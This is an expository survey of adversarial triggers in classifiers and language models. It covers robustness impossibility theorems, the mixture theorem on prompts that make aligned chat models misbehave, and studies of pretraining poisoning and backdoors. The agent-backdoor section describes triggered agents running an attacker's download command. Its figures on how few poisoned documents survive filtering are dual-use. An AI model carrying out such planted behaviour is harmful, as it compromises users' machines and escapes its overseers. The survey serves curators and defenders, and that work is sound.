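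This rough calculation gives the same rate as their theorem. For attacks with ε between ¼*d*<sup>−1/4</sup> and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. They also proved that this is nearly the best possible. If θ is drawn at random and *n* is below a constant times ε²√d / log *d*, every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has, has an expected robust error of about one half, which is no better than always answering "positive". For a fixed ε, robustness therefore takes roughly √d times as much data. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55, but this only indicates the scale because the constants are unknown.

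The attack in the proof is very like a universal trigger. After seeing *n* examples, the learner has a best guess *z* at the centre of the positive class. When data are scarce, all the numbers in *z* are small. Judging from the data alone, new positive inputs come from a cloud around *z* and new negative ones from an identical cloud around −*z*. If no number in *z* exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract *z* from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, which moves both clouds to the same place. No classifier trained on those examples can then do better than chance on average. The attacker applies the same shift to every input in a class, and that shift can be computed from the data and used against any learning algorithm, so Rogers's remark that the attack "hacks" the data is literally true in this model.

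But the theorem assumes that the examples are drawn at random. Someone who already knew θ could write a dataset with a single positive example, θ itself. The same simple rule would then learn *w* = θ and resist the attack, because the weights would contain no noise. So the theorem's limit applies to random collection, and deliberate curation can avoid it. Curators of text have more information than a random sample provides, because they usually know the right label for a given text, but they cannot write down the whole rule as one perfect example.

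How much extra data robustness requires can also depend on the learning method. In a second model, every number in an example is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Classifiers that only add up weighted inputs again need many examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each number to +1 or −1, it undoes any shift smaller than 1, and one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step helped on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, as one would expect if there were too little training data.

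Rounding has no obvious counterpart in text. An inserted "nobody" is already a valid word, so there is nothing to round it back to.

### Tasks in which no classifier is robust

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) considered every possible way of dividing the space of inputs among the labels, which covers every model that training on any dataset could produce.

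Their argument relies on the fact that nearly all points on the surface of a sphere with thousands of dimensions lie close to the equator. Extending one hemisphere slightly therefore covers almost the whole surface. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other region covering half of the sphere grows at least as much when extended by the same distance. So if a classifier assigns a class no more than half of the sphere, almost every point is a short step from the rest, where members of that class would get the wrong label.

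Images fill a cube instead of a sphere, because each of their *n* colour values lies between 0 and 1, but a similar result holds. Pick a random member of a class *c* to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With a probability of at least

1 − U<sub>c</sub> · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets it wrong already or gets it wrong after some change of total length ε. U<sub>c</sub> is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U<sub>c</sub> is 2, and with ε = 1 the probability is 99.94%. Opposite corners of CIFAR-10's cube are about 55 apart, so a change of length 1 is small.

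Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike, so a class of photographs is extremely dense in some parts of the cube and absent from nearly everywhere else. U<sub>c</sub> can then be so large that the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. To separate this effect from the number of pixels, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that doubling the width and height of the images doubles the change needed to fool every classifier, so extra pixels alone do not make classifiers harder to defend. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were also far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

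"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that its title question is ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to an input are measured. It also lists ways around the limit, such as letting the classifier answer "don't know", though an attacker could then alter inputs to get that answer.

One of their theorems comes closer to text, because the attacker may replace *k* of the *n* values with anything and must leave the rest alone. The probability of success is then at least

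1 − 2U<sub>c</sub> · exp(−*k*²/*n*)

With U<sub>c</sub> = 2, replacing 150 of 3,072 values succeeds at least 99.7% of the time. But with *k* = 3, the formula gives a negative lower bound for any input of 13 or more values, whatever the classes look like. So even if the result applied to words as well as numbers, we couldn't use it to tell whether a three-word trigger would work in an ordinary sentence. A classifier could also be vulnerable to changes chosen separately for each input without having a universal trigger.

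### Rare errors can still be close

The same geometry connects how rare errors are with how far away they are. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the version for inputs that follow a normal distribution. Among all sets of errors with a given probability μ, the ones that stay furthest from ordinary inputs lie beyond a flat boundary. It follows that at least half of all inputs are within

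−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ)

standard deviations of an error, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model makes an error on one input in a million, that distance is 4.75 standard deviations. At one in a billion it is 6.00. In 3,072 dimensions a typical input is about 55 standard deviations from the centre, so both distances are short.

A curator who cut the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion would spare ordinary users 99.9% of the failures, but an attacker would have to go at most about a quarter further than before. User messages don't follow a normal distribution, so these numbers do not transfer to text, but they show that making errors much rarer can add little protection against attack.

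### Concentrated data

People recognise photographs despite small changes, which suggests that the assumption of widely spread data does not fit natural images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what a robust classifier requires instead. They proved that if one exists, with a robust error of at most δ against changes of length ε, then at least one class must put a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability into a set with volume no greater than

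*C* · exp(−*n*ε)

where *C* is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. With *n* = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the set fills no more than about 10<sup>−133</sup> of the region. The class has to be concentrated in a minute part of the space.

(The vocabulary is confusing here. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, groups many of the impossibility proofs under "concentration of measure", the tendency of large sets to lie close to almost everything in high dimensions. Pal and colleagues mean that the data themselves occupy very little space, which can help the defender.)

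Concentration alone is not enough, because all the classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class needs its own small set, and at most a share γ of the class's members may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. It labels everything within ε of a class's set as that class, with some adjustment where these regions overlap.

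They give an example on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues had used. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed point P, with its density rising without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. U<sub>c</sub> is infinite for the first class, so the impossibility theorem guarantees nothing about it. A flat cut between the two classes is a robust classifier. Members of the first class are equally likely to be at any distance from P up to 0.1, so an attacker who can move points by 0.01 can move only a tenth of them across the cut. Nearly all members of the other class are much further from the cut.

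Pal and colleagues do not contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose theorem is about spread-out data. Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier exists but give no general way to find it, so their result doesn't show a curator what to do.

Language is certainly concentrated, since hardly any random string of words is a sentence. Separation between classes is harder to establish because it depends on what the attacker can add. If the attacker can insert any word, "not" can turn praise into criticism, so the two classes of film review are one word apart. But if the attacker can add only words that leave the correct label unchanged, a rule that always gives the correct label has no triggers by definition, so the task itself does not rule out a classifier without triggers.

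In principle, a suitable dataset then exists too. It would contain every allowed text up to some length, with every possible addition, and give each version the correct label. The learning method would have to fit these examples perfectly. Three-word triggers alone would require 27 trillion altered copies of every review. Nobody could build this dataset, but it narrows Rogers's doubt, because a proof that no trigger-free dataset exists for such a task would have to assume a limit on the dataset's size or on the learning method.

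### When training misses a robust solution

Some vulnerability does not depend on data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small input changes can fool untrained convolutional networks with random weights. But trained networks are not random, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) had pointed out about earlier results of this kind. Their paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, examines what training does when the data permit a robust network.

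They studied networks with two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input and passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. The second layer adds up the units' outputs with weights of its own. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient flow favours those that classify every example by a set margin while keeping the weights small. (Strictly, it converges to the direction of a point that meets the first-order conditions for this problem, which may not be the best solution.)

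Vardi and colleagues assumed *m* training inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other. A robust network for such data is easy to construct: each unit responds to one training example and outputs zero on all the others. An attacker then has to change an input by a length proportional to √d to alter its label. No network could require a much larger change, since no two inputs are more than 2√d apart.

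Gradient flow does not find that network. Provided both labels are reasonably common and *m* is not too large, every network it can converge to changes its answer on every training example after a shift along

*z* ∝ Σ<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>

with a length of order √(d/m). The attacker subtracts *z* from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. The same *z* works for all of them and for every such network, however many units it has and whatever weights it started with.

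A linear rule shows why such a small shift is enough. Suppose *d* is 10,000 and there are 2,500 training examples, each of length 100 and exactly at right angles to one another. With weights Σ *y*<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/*d*, the rule labels every example correctly, with an output of +1 or −1. Because the rule responds to all 2,500 directions, the attacker can move a tiny distance along each, and the effects add up so that a total shift of length 2 brings the output to zero. The network with one unit per example responds to only one direction near each example, so the attacker needs a shift of about 25 or more. Trained networks are not linear, but Vardi and colleagues proved that they have this weakness too.

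Their theorem covers only the training examples and requires fewer examples than the input has dimensions (*d*). In their experiments, the same shift also flipped nearly all the examples in much larger datasets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both of the theorem's restrictions by assuming that the data form *k* clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. With at least *k* (ln *d*)² training examples, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new inputs accurately. A shift of order √(d/k) still changes the network's answer on almost all of those inputs, although an equally accurate network exists that resists changes of up to √d/8.

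Frei and colleagues also point out that a different learning method, which gives each new input the label of the nearest training example, can avoid the problem if the clusters are tight. An attacker would then have to move the input by a distance proportional to √d to change the label. Since the data are the same in both cases, the weakness comes from the learning method.

Still, an attacker can compute the direction of *z* from the dataset, without seeing the network. The data determine which shift works, and the learning method determines whether such a small shift works at all. The attack in this setting depends on both, so the long dispute over whether triggers come from the data or the model has no single answer here.

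These theorems also don't show that curation must fail, because they only cover what training does with a particular kind of data. If a curator added a shifted copy of every example with its correct label, each copy would be almost parallel to its original. The data would then break the assumption of right angles, and the theorems would no longer apply. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu, Li and colleagues, adding attacked copies of the training images did give some robustness. The theorems also don't cover language models, which have many layers and start from pretrained weights.

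### Language models as mixtures

*Mission Impossible* (2024), a statistical study of attacks on chat models, notes that any change to a prompt is perceptible. It is therefore hard to define a limit on the size of a change to text, like the one used for images.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, did without one. They describe a language model as a probability distribution P over text and split it into two parts:

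P = αP<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)P<sub>+</sub>

P<sub>−</sub> might represent toxic sources in the training data and P<sub>+</sub> everything else. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, though it may be as small as one likes.
- After any prompt whatever, the next sentence from P<sub>−</sub> has an expected score of at most γ, where γ is negative.
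- In text sampled from P<sub>−</sub>, each further sentence is on average more probable under P<sub>−</sub> than under P<sub>+</sub>, by more than β in natural logarithms, no matter how much text came before.

It then follows that for any ε above zero there is a prompt of length

(1/β) · ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

in sentences, after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. The model ends up behaving about as badly as its bad part.

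The prompt works by changing the weights of the two parts. When a text is much more likely to come from P<sub>−</sub>, the model should continue it as P<sub>−</sub> would. Each sentence sampled from P<sub>−</sub> typically multiplies that part's weight, relative to the other's, by about e<sup>β</sup>. So α enters the formula only through its logarithm, and even a very small α gives little protection. With a further assumption about how much the log ratio varies, Wolf and colleagues proved that most sufficiently long samples from P<sub>−</sub> work, so the attacker doesn't need to find a rare string.

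They tried this on Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P<sub>−</sub>. For the behaviours they tested, they put plausible values of ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which would make α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even so, prompts of about three sentences from the substitute were enough to make the chat model behave badly much of the time. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour less likely but also easier to single out.

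Some common protections mean an adversarial prompt has to be longer, but don't prevent it from working. One is to generate *n* answers and show the user the best, which adds ln(*n*)/β sentences to the length needed. At β = 20, the estimate for one behaviour, choosing from 1,000 answers adds about a third of a sentence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that a best-of-*n* method comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. That result is about average reward, which can be high even if one particular prompt still makes the model misbehave.

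Putting fixed text that encourages good behaviour before the user's prompt helps more, because the length of the attack that the theory guarantees then grows in proportion to the length of that text. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a universal trigger, since a string long enough to overcome one sentence of well-behaved text may be too short to overcome ten.

### Objections to the mixture theorem

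Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the formula for P assumes little by itself. The other conditions are more demanding. P<sub>−</sub> has to behave badly after every prompt, even a long and courteous one. It also has to remain distinguishable from P<sub>+</sub> at a steady rate for as long as the text goes on. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if the difference shrinks slowly, but if it disappears quickly, the attacker's prompt may never make P<sub>−</sub> outweigh P<sub>+</sub>.

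Deleting abusive documents only lowers α, but curation could also lower β by adding many benign documents that quote pages of abuse and then answer it calmly. Abusive text would then no longer be strong evidence for P<sub>−</sub>, because P<sub>+</sub> would produce it too. Whether real training responds this way is an empirical question, and Wolf and colleagues estimated that β rose fivefold, rather than falling, after safety training.

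Wolf and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their scores apply only to the model's next sentence, so a long answer would need a different measure. Their experiment depends on how well a fine-tuned copy can stand in for part of a model. The theorem covers models with fixed weights that respond only to text, so it does not apply to methods that intervene inside the model while it runs.

### An illustration with two sources

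The following invented example uses the same mixture to show how differently rarity and resistance to attack respond to cleaner data. A model mixes an unwanted text source P<sub>−</sub>, with weight *a*, and a benign source P<sub>+</sub>, with weight 1 − *a*. After a prompt *s*, the weight of the unwanted source becomes

*a*P<sub>−</sub>(*s*) / ( *a*P<sub>−</sub>(*s*) + (1 − *a*)P<sub>+</sub>(*s*) )

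This is more than one half when

P<sub>−</sub>(*s*) / P<sub>+</sub>(*s*) > (1 − *a*)/*a*

A prompt counts as a trigger here if it crosses that threshold. If each token the attacker writes raises the natural logarithm of the ratio by 1, the attacker needs just over ln((1 − *a*)/*a*) tokens.

For ordinary users, suppose first that their prompts come from P<sub>+</sub>. The average of the ratio over such prompts is

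Σ<sub>s</sub> P<sub>+</sub>(*s*) · P<sub>−</sub>(*s*)/P<sub>+</sub>(*s*) ≤ 1

because P<sub>+</sub>(*s*) cancels and the probabilities P<sub>−</sub>(*s*) add up to at most 1. Markov's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative and has an average of at most 1 reaches a value *t* with probability at most 1/*t*. Setting *t* to the threshold shows that a benign prompt crosses it with probability at most *a*/(1 − *a*).

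| Weight *a* of the unwanted source | Tokens the attacker needs | Benign prompts that cross the threshold, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7 | About 1 in a thousand |
| One in a million | 14 | About 1 in a million |
| One in a billion | 21 | About 1 in a billion |

Cutting *a* from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the ceiling on accidental triggers a thousandfold, but the attacker needs only seven more tokens. The attacker can add them by continuing to write in the style of P<sub>−</sub>. They would be a serious obstacle if the attacker had to try strings at random.

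The thousandfold gain assumes that users follow P<sub>+</sub>, but real users may not. For example, a moderator may paste in an abusive message and ask whether it breaks the rules. If one message in 10,000 contains 50 tokens of such text, and each token raises the log ratio by 1, all of those messages cross the threshold at every weight in the table. The trigger rate then stays at or above one in 10,000 however far the curator reduces *a*, unless the unwanted source is removed completely. Only measurements on real messages can show how common such cases are.

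Trained networks are not exact mixtures either. An exact mixture weights the two sources correctly even for a string that both would almost never produce. A network's training text contains hardly anything like "zoning tapping fiennes", so its response to that string depends on how it extrapolates. The bound on benign prompts does not cover triggers that arise this way, and lowering *a* does not necessarily make them longer.

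## Triggers planted in the training data

The triggers described so far arose by accident, and attackers had to find them. An attacker who can add text to a training set can instead plant a trigger by inserting examples that pair a chosen string with a chosen behaviour. In a sentiment dataset, these might be film reviews that contain one odd word and carry the label "positive", whether they praise the film or not. The model learns this link as it would any other pattern, and labels almost any review containing that word "positive". Researchers call the inserted examples poisoned data and the resulting behaviour a backdoor.

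Ordinary reviews don't contain the trigger word, so the model handles them much as it would have without the poisoned data, and a normal accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem.

An attack can therefore be dependable even when the trigger rate is tiny. The attacker has good reason to pick a string that users never type, since accidental failures would alert the developer. For example, there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters. If users sent a billion messages, each with one such string chosen at random, the chance that any of them matched the attacker's string would be about 7 in a million. The attacker can use the string at any time, but searching for it may be impractical for anyone else, so a backdoor can even meet the goal of difficult search against everyone except the person who planted it.

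### How many documents an attacker needs

Pretraining is the easiest stage for an attacker to reach, because developers take much of the text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more of it, and the attack looked less practical as models grew.

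Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The rest, all smaller models, got about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

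The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter ones, but the extra clean text did not protect them.

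Clean text probably gives little protection because it hardly ever contains the trigger. Gibberish therefore follows the trigger every time in the poisoned corpus, however many clean documents there are. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by clean text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

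Writing gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic calls it low-stakes in its own account of the study. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

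### What a random sample would catch

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest corpus, or one token in about 619,000. If clean documents have the same average length, about one document in 619,000 is poisoned. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the share is 0.0035%, or one token in about 28,600.

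The formula for an attacker who draws natural inputs at random also gives the chance that a curator who reads documents at random encounters at least one poisoned document.

| Documents read | Chance of meeting a poisoned one, 12 billion tokens | Chance of meeting a poisoned one, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 80% |

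One person reading a million documents at one minute each would need about eight working years. This check also gets weaker as the corpus grows, but the attack does not, at least in these experiments.

A curator who reads a poisoned document may also fail to recognise it, because a single page that ends in gibberish looks like any other broken web page. The sign of an attack is that many documents contain the same string followed by the same kind of text, and a curator must see at least two of them to notice the pattern. A sample from the largest corpus would need nearly three million documents to have a 95% chance of including two. A computer can search the whole corpus for repeated strings instead, but many harmless strings also appear in 250 documents, so the curator needs some idea of what to look for.

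### Harder behaviours and later training

*SilentCall* (2026) suggests that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. It tested backdoors in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up about half of the data. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 examples. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this behaviour took more examples to teach.

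The clean examples in those runs helped the attack by keeping the behaviour tied to the trigger. With too few of them, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, which made it easy to catch. Diluting poisoned data can therefore help the attacker, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that in small models dilution can even strengthen the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of whether backdoors last, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attack counted as successful on a test prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

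One trigger was a row of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary, a file path containing the name of a particular company. The largest model's success rates hardly changed over the three stages of clean training:

| Trigger | After first stage | After second stage | After third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
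| Rare punctuation | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of clean requests. On the punctuation test's tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it, with or without a trigger.

The 92.7% result required about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 used in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tried about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, but only with the rare punctuation. The command then appeared on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study but barely worked for this behaviour. The summary of *Agentic Backdoors* mentions the 92% and the smallest dose in one sentence, so readers could think they belong to the same trigger.

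The file path also shows that a planted trigger can be rare across all users but common within one group. Suppose that one user in 100,000 works at the named company and that all of these employees' requests contain such a path. If all users send equally many requests, the trigger appears in at most 0.001% of requests overall. At the company, almost every request could set off the backdoor, and the attacker doesn't have to type anything. Paths that were not in the poisoned documents also set off the backdoor just as well, so a curator could not block the trigger with a list of exact strings.

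Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. With the file path, the attack still succeeded 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of the time after all the clean training, from the smallest model to the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* when they used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Their poison had no special trigger, so clean fine-tuning may have had more opportunity to change the behaviour. The lack of a trigger also means that any user who asks about the two companies could encounter the planted preference.

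### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

Many defences against backdoors look for outliers in the training data, on the theory that examples inserted by an attacker differ from the rest. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this approach can't work in general, because a planted trigger is just another feature of the data.

They support this with experiments on photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in a training set and left the labels alone. The labels were still correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else now pushed the model towards "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", because of the pictures in that class.

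The same holds for text. In SNLI, the word "nobody" predicts the label "contradiction" because of how paid workers wrote their hypotheses. An attacker could have produced an identical dataset by inserting the same sentences on purpose. A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, it needs an assumption about natural data or about the attack.

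Khaddaj and colleagues went through existing defences and identified the assumption behind each group:

- Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside a trained network. An attacker who knows this can design examples that don't.
- Others assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a small patch. A hat gets past them.
- Another defence assumes that poisoned examples never help the model with clean ones. Poisoned examples with correct labels can break this assumption.
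- A further group assumes that common features are enough for good accuracy, so a model can do without anything that appears in only a few examples. Real datasets contain many rare features that matter.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the average output of models trained on data with exactly *k* examples of a feature, tested on other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which a model prefers the label that the example carries in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

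s(*k*) = g(*k* + 1) − g(*k*)

For a backdoor to work, the output has to be low without poisoned examples and high with all of them. If it rises from −5 to +5 over 500 examples, the average strength, or rise per example, is 0.02, so the strength must be at least 0.02 at some point. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, at one chosen value of *k*, the trigger is stronger by a clear margin than any other feature with the same number of examples. If an attack doesn't meet this condition, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and they see no reason why a defence should then single out the planted one.

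The assumption makes it possible to prove that the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. The proof holds if the trigger is strong enough and if adding up a separate contribution from each training example approximates the model's output accurately enough. Solving the problem exactly takes too much computation, so the practical method, which the proof doesn't cover, searches for approximate solutions, scores each training example by how often it appears in them, and removes the highest-scoring examples.

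In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about two to three points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the tests and worse in the other two, by 13 points in one case.

One test also showed a weakness in the new assumption. When 5% of the images were poisoned, a random half of the dataset already contained so many of them that adding another had almost no effect. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, and the measure barely separated poisoned images from clean ones. Using smaller random subsets solved the problem, but the researchers could diagnose it because they knew which images were poisoned, which a curator would not know. The method also required training 100,000 models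 for each test, which is infeasible for a large language model.

On a clean dataset, the same method would still remove the examples with the highest scores, which presumably contain strong natural features. These are false alarms for someone who only wants to keep attackers out, but removing them may still help produce a dataset without triggers, since the word "nobody" misleads a model whether or not anyone planted it. Removing such examples can reduce accuracy, as other forms of balancing do.

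### What curators can exclude

Filters can remove poisoned examples that have a known form. If every poisoned example contains the same odd string, a curator who knows the string can find them all with one search. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues showed that triggers that vary between examples escape filters built for fixed ones.

General quality filters mostly miss poison, which they aren't designed to detect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran the poisoned data from three published attacks through four public filtering pipelines, together with clean versions of the same examples. The survival rates of poisoned and clean examples never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned examples survived. A filter that removes hard-to-predict text responded slightly to a rare-word trigger in film reviews, but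 the public pipelines don't include that filter.

Such filters can still reduce the number of poisoned documents by throwing away most of the web. Graf and colleagues simulated what happens to text that an attacker posts as comments on web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The filters were hardly selective, since only 7.2% of pages with natural comments passed them. Overall, an attempt on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker who needs 250 documents would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. This is a real obstacle, though they think automated posting could overcome it.

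Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, so it works against an attacker who publishes the same page many times. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of tools that website owners use to feed junk to AI companies' crawlers. One site reused its pages under many addresses, so its 179 archived copies contained only 55 distinct documents. Another tool wrote a new text for every request, and all 14 of its archived documents were different. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study would probably survive deduplication too, because each had its own opening text and gibberish.

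Provenance records show where and when a text was collected, so they can distinguish between two identical sentences if one comes from a known annotator and the other from an anonymous account. Zhang and colleagues found one page of a junk generator's output in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset, and matched its timestamp to the second with a record in the web archive from which FineWeb was built. People had already named the site on Reddit, so a developer could have blocked it without analysing its text. But a record of the source gives little information about who wrote each part of a page, since a reputable newspaper's articles and the comments strangers post under them can share the same web address.

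Some datasets contain only web addresses, and an attacker may replace the content at an address before a user downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends publishing a cryptographic hash of each item so that users can detect changes. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and it almost certainly changes if the content does. The paper also describes how an attacker can edit a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot. Saving pages in random order makes the time of each page's snapshot hard to predict, and waiting before including new edits gives moderators time to undo malicious ones.

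None of this removes poison that was already on the page when the curator first collected it. A hash only shows whether the text has changed since then. A frozen copy does give the defender time, though. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their examples first, while defenders can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. If someone later discovers a new kind of attack, a developer can search the frozen copy for it, though the model may need retraining.

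A model trained on a clean dataset can still have a backdoor, because the person who trains it can add one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can do this by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if someone verifies that the training followed the agreed procedure. Using the backdoor requires a secret key, which the trainer holds and can share.

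## How often triggers occur in ordinary user input

An attacker who plants a backdoor picks a string that ordinary users never type. Rogers wanted curators to make all other triggers just as unlikely in ordinary use. To check whether they have succeeded, curators need to estimate the trigger rate, the probability that a natural input falls in the trigger set.

### One string and the whole set

A nonsense string found by search is extremely unlikely to appear in ordinary user input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> sequences of six tokens. If users typed tokens at random and sent a billion messages a day, each with 1,000 places where a six-token string could start, any particular string would turn up about once in 44 trillion years.

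Most nonsense is even rarer in real user input than in random text, because users don't type at random. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, found that the words in the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times in a standard set of film reviews, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews.

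The trigger rate is the total probability of all the inputs that set off the behaviour, and there may be a great many of them. If one in a million six-token strings worked as a trigger, there would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> triggers, and a random string would have a one-in-a-million chance of being one. That chance doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

For some classifiers, the share of strings that cause errors is far higher. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports attacks on classifiers for six tasks, including film reviews and fake news. Three-word triggers found by search succeeded 19% to 46% of the time, depending on the task and the type of search. Three random words succeeded 4% to 21% of the time. Many of the texts misclassified because of random words were presumably borderline cases, and users don't add random words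 to their messages. Still, an estimate based on the probability of one string would not have counted any of these failures.

Other triggers are common words. "Nobody" is one, and *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) gives another case from MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI. Inserting "with" and "math" at fixed positions in the second sentence cut a model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.87% to 0.8%. (Some of those pairs may no longer have been entailed with the extra words in them.)

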